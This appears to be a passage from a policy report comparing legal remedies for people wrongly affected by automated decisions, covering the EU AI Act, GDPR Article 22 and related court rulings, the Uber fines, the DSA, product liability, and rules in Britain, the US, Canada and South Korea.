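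One of the most disputed questions in drafting the Act was whether it should only regulate products or also give individuals strong rights. Neither the European Commission's proposal nor the member states' position included a right to an explanation. Parliament added it late, at least indirectly because of wording Wendehorst had proposed in an earlier opinion for the same Austrian ministry. That gives her some stake in article 86, which makes her criticism of its enforcement more persuasive.

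BEUC welcomes the right but worries that it will become a formality. A consumer can complain under article 85 only if she has grounds to suspect a breach, and she may be unable to tell whether the bank's staff properly supervised the software or whether its data was biased. In BEUC's words, "A right to complain without actionable information is not effective." In January 2026 it asked for official guidelines with four main changes:

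- Explanations should contain enough to reveal a possible breach of the Act or of other laws.
- Deployers should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.
- A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should give its reasons within a short, fixed time.
- A consumer should have a clear path from an unsatisfactory explanation to a complaint.

Giving reasons for refusing an explanation seems the best value. It would cost a bank very little, and the borrower would learn whether the bank was relying on an old model, on another law, or on the claim that it had used no AI. Automatic explanations would reach far more people, but under article 86 a person has to ask for one, so guidelines could encourage automatic explanations but not require them. BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary. The omnibus did not change the wording of article 85 or 86, but it added deployers'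 duties under article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines, which could improve the notices.

BEUC may also expect too much from an explanation. A bank that bought its model may not know how well the provider tested it, and a borrower could not judge the test results anyway. An authority or equality body with access to the provider's documents is much better placed to find faults in the testing.

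There is a case for treating the Act as product-safety law. A regulator that makes a provider repair or withdraw a bad credit model protects every future applicant at every lender using it, including people who would never have complained. Whether a particular refusal was wrong depends on lending rules, which a credit regulator or court knows better than an AI authority. Article 85 applies alongside other remedies, and the Act's preamble assumes that effective ones already exist.

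The comparison with product safety does not hold for people the system has already harmed. The owner of a recalled car gets it back repaired, but when a provider withdraws a faulty credit model, its past refusals still stand, and the Act does not require anyone to review them.

The assumption about other remedies is also doubtful. Wendehorst and Dorffner find that Austrian law has no general remedy when a public authority fails to explain a decision. The person affected might have to request a formal refusal and then appeal against it, and Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt this is enough. They suggest that EU countries may be obliged to create an individual right of complaint, like the one in data protection law. Countries could do this in national law without waiting for the Act to be amended. They could also require the authority handling a complaint to tell the complainant what it did, as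 the European Parliament originally wanted.

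## What do other EU laws add?

The borrower whose file listed a stranger's missed payment has to find a remedy in laws other than the AI Act. The most useful EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and makes no exception for older models. She can ask the bank for a copy of her data and have the false entry corrected, and the bank normally has a month to respond. If the bank has sent the entry to anyone else, it generally has to tell them about the correction. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions and lets people claim compensation.

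### Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when software alone made the decision and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: an automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice treats the right as a ban, so an organisation breaks the law by making such a decision even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

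- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, so a benefit claimant may have stronger rights in one country than another.

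The right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR goes further than Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people only a right to an explanation. But Article 22 doesn't specify how much evidence should change the decision, or require a reviewer who is independent of the organisation. Guidance from EU regulators fills some of these gaps. Its standard is much the same as the one in the British guidance on meaningful involvement, and the reviewer should also consider any information the person has added. An employee who only rereads the file containing the stranger's missed payment would not meet this standard.

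### When a score is the decision

A credit agency can argue that it only calculates scores and makes no decisions, and the lender can argue that its staff make them. If both arguments succeeded, Article 22 would rarely apply to credit.

The Court of Justice addressed this problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, she could not have got a proper explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Mary Louis was in much the same position with her landlord and SafeRent.

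The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. In the SCHUFA case, a German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A lender that also reads payslips and accepts 40% of low scorers could argue that the ruling does not cover its decisions. An applicant would struggle to rebut this argument, because only the lender knows how many low scorers it accepts.

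In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.

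This last option is a counterfactual explanation, so an agency could choose an accurate one that leaves out the false entry. But the court linked the explanation to the customer's right to contest the decision, which gives her a good argument that an explanation that omits the error is inadequate.

Dun & Bradstreet had objected that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the customer may see. Austrian law had normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the court held that a country cannot settle the question in advance. The procedure seems a sensible compromise because someone independent can inspect the method without showing it to competitors, though few people would spend years in litigation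 over a phone contract.

### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that followed: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, and €824.99 million in August 2026 for automated decisions.

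The 2026 fine was for deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers with low customer ratings could also lose their accounts, sometimes permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions, and that they significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver cannot earn. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, places the conduct between 2018 and 2022, though The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* says it began in 2020.

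Uber has said it will appeal. It denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation, and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out other years, other reasons for deactivation, and drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total.

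As in the Italian loan case, none of the fine goes to the people affected. The Dutch authority set the amount as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, so it reflects the company's size rather than the drivers' losses. No driver is known to have received compensation or an account back because of the decision, although Uber suspended some of them eight years ago, in 2018. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

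Some drivers got further by suing. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in three of the cases. Uber had not heard the drivers, or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The court therefore expected Uber to prove that its human review was meaningful, which drivers could not have disproved from outside the company. According to Worker Info Exchange, a group that supported the drivers, a lower court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of them the information they were due. The penalties did not compensate the drivers for lost earnings.

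A 2024 directive on platform work, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, should protect future drivers better. It requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform to give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. This is much closer to full redress than anything in the AI Act, but it covers only people who work through platforms, and it came too late for the French drivers.

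### Claiming compensation

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because an organisation broke the regulation can claim compensation from it. The claimant has to prove three things:

- the organisation broke the GDPR
- she suffered damage
- the breach caused the damage

If a driver who normally earns €120 a day after costs is unlawfully suspended for ten days, she loses €1,200, and her past earnings are good evidence of that amount. But Uber could argue that a human reviewer would have suspended her too, so the lack of human review did not cause the loss. She has a strong reply if the fraud alert was wrong, but if it was right, she may have been denied a proper procedure without losing any money as a result.

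The borrower has a similar problem. If the refusal forces her to borrow €10,000 elsewhere for a year at 15% interest instead of 9%, she pays about €600 more. To recover that money, she has to show that the bank would have accepted her if her file had been correct, so she needs to know the bank's threshold and have her score recalculated.

People can also claim for distress, and the Court of Justice has ruled that the distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. But it ruled in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, and it has since held that compensation must not punish the organisation. Awards for distress are often small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for people who had lost control of their data in a leak from Facebook. At that rate, 170 drivers would receive €17,000 in total, compared with a fine of €825 million.

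Collective claims are the obvious answer when individual awards are small, but they require evidence of who was affected, which in the Uber case is in the company's records. The Dutch decision should help prove the breach, but Uber can contest it for years. The court would still need to calculate each driver's loss or set a standard amount.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. The amendments to the AI Act have passed, but those to the GDPR have not.

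The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also wanted to state that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, if a human alternative would have been equally effective, a court can take that as a sign that automation was not necessary.

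There is a reasonable argument for the contract change. A bank can always hire someone to read loan applications, so on a very strict reading automation is never necessary and the contract exception has no use. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) calls the change the Commission's "most useful clarification" of Article 22. Barczentewicz thinks regulators interpret the GDPR too broadly. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, takes the opposing view and warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention a formality.

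Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's wording to the case of the four deactivated drivers. Under that wording, Uber would have had a stronger defence, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though a person could have made the decisions.

The national governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, have resisted much of this. In February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) deleted the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. By May, Barczentewicz reports, the Council had brought back a rewrite that kept the "right not to be subject" and moved the contract change into the preamble. In June, the Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) also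 put the contract change in the preamble and kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A preamble does not bind courts the way an article does, but they use it to interpret the law, so a lender could still rely on it.

Governments agreed their final position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The two sides can negotiate a final text only after Parliament has agreed its position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until then, Article 22 remains as it is.

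How much the contract change would matter depends on the decision. Experiments on human review suggest that a person who approves a model's output often misses its errors, so a loan applicant might lose little if the bank dropped that step and reviewed complaints properly. But suspension stops a driver's income at once, and a review a month later comes too late to help with that month's rent. A careful check before the suspension is worth much more to her than a right to contest it afterwards.

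The proposed limits on data requests could do more harm to redress than the rewrite of Article 22. The Commission would let companies refuse a request if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. According to Turki, an employer could use this against a worker who is collecting evidence for a dispute. The drivers in Amsterdam used data requests to obtain information that helped their claims. The Council's June draft is narrower because the company would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. The February draft gives the example of someone who asks for data hoping to be refused so that she can demand compensation. A company should be able to refuse such a request, but the final text should also state that wanting evidence for a complaint is not abuse.

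### Complaints about online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, has the most detailed complaint procedure for decisions that are often automated. It covers decisions to remove or hide a post, stop payments, or suspend an account. Small platforms are mostly exempt. For the others, it works as follows:

1. The platform tells the user what it has done and why, and whether it used automation.
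2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives it good enough reason to, and may not decide complaints by software alone.
3. If she is still dissatisfied, or does not want to complain to the platform first, she can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform normally pays the rest.
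4. The body normally decides within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.

The European Commission reports that users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the internal procedure since 2024, and that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%. As with insurance appeals, the 30% is not an error rate, but it shows that a free complaint procedure, built into the service where people see the decision, can correct a very large number of errors.

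These complaints may receive little human attention. Spending one minute on each of the 165 million complaints would take about 1,500 years of full-time work. The DSA requires only that qualified staff supervise the process, so platforms can automate much of it.

Far fewer disputes reach the outside bodies. According to the Commission, these bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms together were rejecting tens of millions of complaints every six months, so probably fewer than one rejected complaint in 10,000 reached an outside body. Many of the rejected complaints were probably trivial, but a trader who has lost the account she uses to reach customers has good reason to take her complaint further.

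Reversal rates also depend on whether the platform cooperates. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received almost 10,000 disputes in its first months, and about a third were within its remit. It issued roughly 1,500 decisions and found against the platform in more than three-quarters of them. But that share includes default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform fails to send the disputed material, whether or not the platform was wrong.

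Because the outcome is not binding, the more important number is how often platforms restore the post or account after losing. A user whose platform ignores the decision can still go to court, and the DSA lets her seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of its rules. If the platform followed those rules but still made a wrong decision, she needs another basis for her claim, such as her contract.

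### Product liability for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, people disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

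A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in three ways.

Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

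This is close to what critics of the English presumption about computers want, and it suits AI well. Suppose hospital software recommends the wrong dose of a drug. The patient can't examine the model, but she can show that the dose was far too high and that she became ill soon afterwards. The manufacturer then has to produce its records or risk losing the case.

The directive's new rules would not help most people described in this report, because they cover only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. They exclude property and data used only for work. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

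| Error | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software recommends the wrong dose | Injury and resulting lost earnings | Yes |
| Heating software causes a fire | Damage to a home | Yes |
| A faulty update deletes family photos | Loss of private data | Yes |
| A credit model wrongly refuses a loan | Higher interest elsewhere | No |
| A hiring model rejects someone because of age | Lost salary | No |
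| A wrongly stopped benefit leads to diagnosed depression | Psychological harm | Uncertain |

In the last case, the claimant has suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, but she would also have to persuade a court that software for calculating benefits was unsafe, not just inaccurate. The manufacturer would probably reply that any harm came from the agency's decision. The directive does not normally make the agency liable either, since it applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not the organisations that use a product.

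There are good reasons to leave out financial loss. One faulty credit model could affect hundreds of thousands of applicants, and a developer liable for all their losses even when it wasn't careless might be unable to get insurance. Most countries are also more cautious about compensating financial loss than injury. Oddly, though, the exclusion gives someone whose photos disappear an easier claim than someone who loses a job.

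### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims under national law that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system. It did not limit the kinds of damage, so where national law already allowed claims for discrimination or financial loss, it would have made them easier to prove. The Commission gave the example of a job applicant who suffered discrimination from recruitment software.

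The proposal would have given courts two main powers. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if that party refused. It could also have presumed that a proven fault had caused the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. For example, an applicant who showed that a developer had failed to test its model for age bias would not have had to prove how that failure led the model to reject her.

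In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that another law would add cost and uncertainty before anyone knew how those two worked. Some members of the European Parliament agreed that the directive was premature. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on it, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He and consumer groups argued that victims and companies would both face 27 different national systems.

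The critics have the better argument about evidence. The AI Act gives a rejected applicant no right to the provider's test results, and the GDPR does not give her access to other applicants' results, which she would need to show a pattern. EU discrimination law helps somewhat, since an employer has to justify itself once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But she may have trouble establishing those facts without company records that the directive would have let a court order disclosed.

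The directive would have achieved less than its supporters sometimes implied. It would not have created a new right to compensation, and the applicant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused her damage, which is often the hardest step when someone is refused a job or loan.

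## What redress rights exist outside the EU?

Outside the EU, most laws on automated decisions also do more to help people get an explanation than to help them get the decision changed or receive compensation. The table compares eight sets of rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Independent body | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | Yes | Of the individual decision | Yes, on request | Data protection regulator, courts | Yes, by suing |
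| US federal credit law | Yes, after a refusal | Main reasons | No | Federal regulators, courts | Yes, by suing |
| US constitution (government benefits) | Yes | Enough to contest the decision | A hearing | Impartial hearing officer, courts | Sometimes |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | Within 30 days | If commercially reasonable | Attorney general | No |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes, before use | On request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Privacy agency, attorney general | No |
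| Canada's federal directive | Yes | Depends on impact level | Humans decide at the top two levels | Only existing appeal bodies | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, within limits | Under data protection law, with exceptions | Data protection commission | Under data protection law |
| Council of Europe convention | Where appropriate | Enough to contest the decision | Not specified | A complaint to an authority | Left to each country |

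Only the American credit and constitutional rules have a long public record of corrected errors and payments. There seem to be no official figures for the other rules on how many people have asked for a review, how many decisions changed, or how much money people received.

### Britain's new safeguards

Britain had the same ban on significant automated decisions as the EU until 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced it. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

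An organisation can now make such decisions on almost any legal ground, including its own legitimate interests. The new text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, keeps two restrictions. A decision that uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or a law. An organisation also cannot use "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes Parliament has approved in advance, as its legal ground.

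Lenders could often use the old exception for contracts, so the change probably matters more to employers, who would have struggled to show that rejecting applicants by software was necessary for a contract. A rejected applicant can no longer argue that the automated decision was banned in the first place. She has to show that the employer failed to provide one of four safeguards:

- information about the decision
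- a chance to make representations
- human intervention
- a way to contest the decision

The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets fairly demanding standards for all four safeguards. The information has to concern the person's own case, so repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. A refused borrower might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found. The reviewer should see all the data the system used, consider any new evidence and have the authority to change the result. The organisation has a month to act on a request, or three if it is complex.

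Under these rules, the borrower whose file listed a stranger's missed payment would probably see that payment in the explanation. A person would also have to consider her proof that it was not hers, while the EU AI Act gives her only the explanation. But the reviewer would work for the lender, and these rules do not require an independent appeal.

The safeguards also do not cover many decisions. They do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can change what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations that Parliament approves. The ICO also says that software applying a simple rule that a human set may not be making a decision. Its example is a shop that automatically declines certain payment cards. On that reasoning, hiring software with a fixed age limit might escape the safeguards, although discrimination law would still apply. This gap is worrying because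 simple rules caused some of the largest known scandals.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The true numbers are probably higher, because some employers in the ICO's recruitment review had probably mislabelled automated decisions as decision support.

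The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty. It does not ask them to publish the results, so the guidance will not help outsiders learn how well the safeguards work. The guidance is not final. The ICO had planned to finish it in the summer, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called it "forthcoming" on 13 November. A statutory code of practice should follow, though in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter does not expect it to take effect until 2027.

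If an organisation ignores the rules, a person can complain to the ICO or sue for compensation. Complaining may achieve little. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints, called its new system for sorting them a "digital bin", and threatened legal action. As in the EU, someone who sues must prove that the breach caused their loss.

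### Judicial review of public decisions

When a British public body uses AI to assist an official, the new safeguards usually do not apply, but the person affected can ask a court for judicial review. The court checks whether the body acted lawfully, whether or not software was involved. Several established grounds suit AI-assisted decisions well:

- **Failing to make enquiries.** A public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before deciding. A council that can't explain where its data came from or how good it is may struggle to show that it did, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*.
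- **Giving up discretion.** The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who could choose between many outcomes but reduces the choice to yes or no because that is what the algorithm recommends.
- **Considering irrelevant factors.** In 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams in England, a statistical formula set students' grades partly from their schools' past results. Pinsent Masons argues that other students' performance cannot be relevant to the grade one student deserves. The government abandoned the grades within days, so no court ruled on them.

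Some claimants have won. In 2020 the campaigner Ed Bridges won a Court of Appeal case against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the legal framework for using the technology was insufficient, the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not met its duty to consider equality. Bridges received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no money.

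A case the same year did more for the people affected. Danielle Johnson and three other working mothers received Universal Credit, a benefit that depends on monthly earnings. When their normal payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid them early, and the benefits system sometimes counted two salaries in one month and none in the next, although their pay had not changed. The Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by not making an exception, and the government changed the regulations that November. The system used a simple rule, not AI, but the ruling helped everyone with the same problem, including people who had never complained.

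Judicial review is a poor way to correct most individual errors. It normally has to begin within three months, so an audit that exposes a faulty model a year later may come too late. A judge who finds a decision unlawful usually sends it back to the same body, which can lawfully reach the same result. Damages are rare, and judicial review does not cover decisions by private lenders or landlords.

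The Law Commission has begun a project on automated decisions by public bodies. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Commission thinks judicial review may not be well suited to these decisions. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, is more hopeful, and thinks administrative law could help if it became more sophisticated about matters such as which metrics to use in judging a system and how far one error can spread. Judges would need technical help for that. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes regular audits that could include expert evidence for judicial review cases. This seems a good idea, because claimants can rarely afford to test a model themselves.

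### Reasons for refusing credit in America

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before anyone worried about machine learning. Two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, work together:

1. The lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her how to get them.
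2. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.
3. If she disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify.

The lender would have to tell the borrower with the stranger's missed payment that late payments had counted against her, and she could find the entry in her free report. The agency would have to remove the entry if it could not show that the payment was hers. But neither law requires the lender to reconsider her application or have a person review it, so she would have to apply again. The lender's reasons are also less useful when the error is in the model rather than the data, because "insufficient credit history" can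 be an accurate reason even if the model gives it far too much weight.

The evidence on the disputes is unusually good. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports from the three main agencies with researchers' help. About one in four found an error that could affect their score, and one in five got at least one report corrected after disputing it. Roughly one in 20 saw a score rise by more than 25 points. Participants joined for reasons other than an existing complaint, so the results are a much better guide to the error rate than the number of ordinary disputes would be. However, the study measured errors in files and did not count wrongly refused loans. People checking a report alone would probably find fewer mistakes.

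The Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets people sue. If a company wilfully breaks the law, each person can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss, which avoids the main obstacle to compensation under the GDPR. They can also claim punitive damages.

The best-known case involved TransUnion, one of the three agencies. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, though checking dates of birth would have ruled him out. A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people with false flags. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered enough harm to claim damages in federal court. TransUnion later settled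 for $9 million. The software was very crude, but the case shows that one person's complaint can lead to compensation for many others with the same problem.

### Benefit cuts and due process

The US constitution forbids government from taking away someone's property without due process of law, and property can include a benefit the person is entitled to. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how far a better one would reduce that risk, and what the better one would cost the government. Someone whose benefit provides the carer who gets them out of bed has a great deal to lose if that benefit is cut, so the government normally has to give them proper reasons and a fair hearing.

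Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. After many budgets fell, the state refused to reveal the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012 and obtained it. Its experts found that the state had discarded most of the original data because of errors and built the formula from the small, unreliable set of records that remained. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the tool produced arbitrary results and violated due process. He also found that the state's notices did not explain the cuts well enough for people to challenge them. The state settled the following year and agreed to develop a new method. The case covered about 4,000 people, most of whom could not have paid for an expert to examine the formula.

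Arkansas made a similar change in 2016, replacing nurses' judgement about home care with an algorithm. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Kevin De Liban and his colleagues challenged the system in court, where it emerged that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm, mainly because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. A separate federal case concerned due process, and a group of claimants reportedly received $460,000 in 2023.

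Neither state used machine learning. Both cases exposed faults that an individual appeal would probably have missed, because a hearing officer who takes the formula as given can check only whether staff entered the right answers. But the cases took years and depended on free lawyers. Due process also does not apply to private companies, so it would not have helped Mary Louis against her landlord.

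### Colorado and California

Two US state laws will cover many private-sector decisions from 1 January 2027. One is a Colorado law that in May 2026 replaced the state's broader 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The 2024 law would have given people an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The new law will start on time unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

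Colorado's new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision such as refusing someone a flat or a job, so it covers many AI-assisted decisions that Britain's rules do not. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the software's role in plain language. The person affected can ask for their data, have factual errors corrected and request human review.

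Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists the requirements for the reviewer, who needs training, the authority to override the result, and enough information to understand the system. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. If Louis had applied for a flat in Colorado under this law, someone would have had to read her rent references. However, the company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a landlord with hundreds of applicants for each flat will probably argue that reviews don't meet that condition.

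If the company refuses, the person cannot sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise doesn't bind the state. He asks that companies get at least 12 months to comply once the rules are final. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules. Either way, one wrongly refused tenant is unlikely to get much help from the state in the first year.

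California's regulations take effect the same day but have a "vastly different" threshold, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only businesses subject to the state's privacy law. That law exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies handle under federal rules, so it may give little help to someone refused a loan.

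Where the Californian rules do apply, a business has to give notice before it uses the software. A person can opt out, or ask afterwards how the system reached its result. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, and there are further exceptions for some decisions about hiring and work. This gives businesses a reason to offer appeals, since many would rather hear a few than run a second, manual process for everyone who opts out, though nobody yet knows how many people will appeal. The rules do not let people sue for damages.

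### Canada and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Before using a system, a department answers a published questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Typical effect on people | Explanation | Who can decide |
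|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief and reversible | A general one, such as a web page | Software |
| 2 | Short-term, probably reversible | With each refusal | Software |
| 3 | Lasting and hard to reverse | With each refusal | A human |
| 4 | Permanent | With each refusal | A human |

At every level, the department only has to tell people about existing ways to challenge a decision. The directive uses "recourse" to mean contesting a decision. It creates no new right to appeal or to compensation, so the value of this recourse depends on what other laws provide. A level 2 decision in a department with a strong appeal system could therefore be easier to correct than a level 3 decision in a department without one.

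Canada's immigration department uses software to approve part of some visa applications, but never to refuse an application or recommend refusal. An officer decides the applications that the software does not approve. An applicant whom the software wrongly fails to approve may still wait longer and face closer scrutiny.

Quebec gives people stronger rights against private companies. Since September 2023, a company there has had to tell people when software alone makes a decision about them. On request, it must disclose the data it used, and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. People can also put their case to an employee who can review the decision. If an unlawful and intentional breach of certain privacy rights causes harm, courts must award punitive damages of at least C$1,000.

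South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for loan assessment and recruitment. Companies have to tell users about the AI, arrange human oversight and prepare to explain the main criteria behind its results, as far as this is technically feasible. Fines are low, at up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. The act does not give a rejected applicant a right to have the decision changed or to be compensated.

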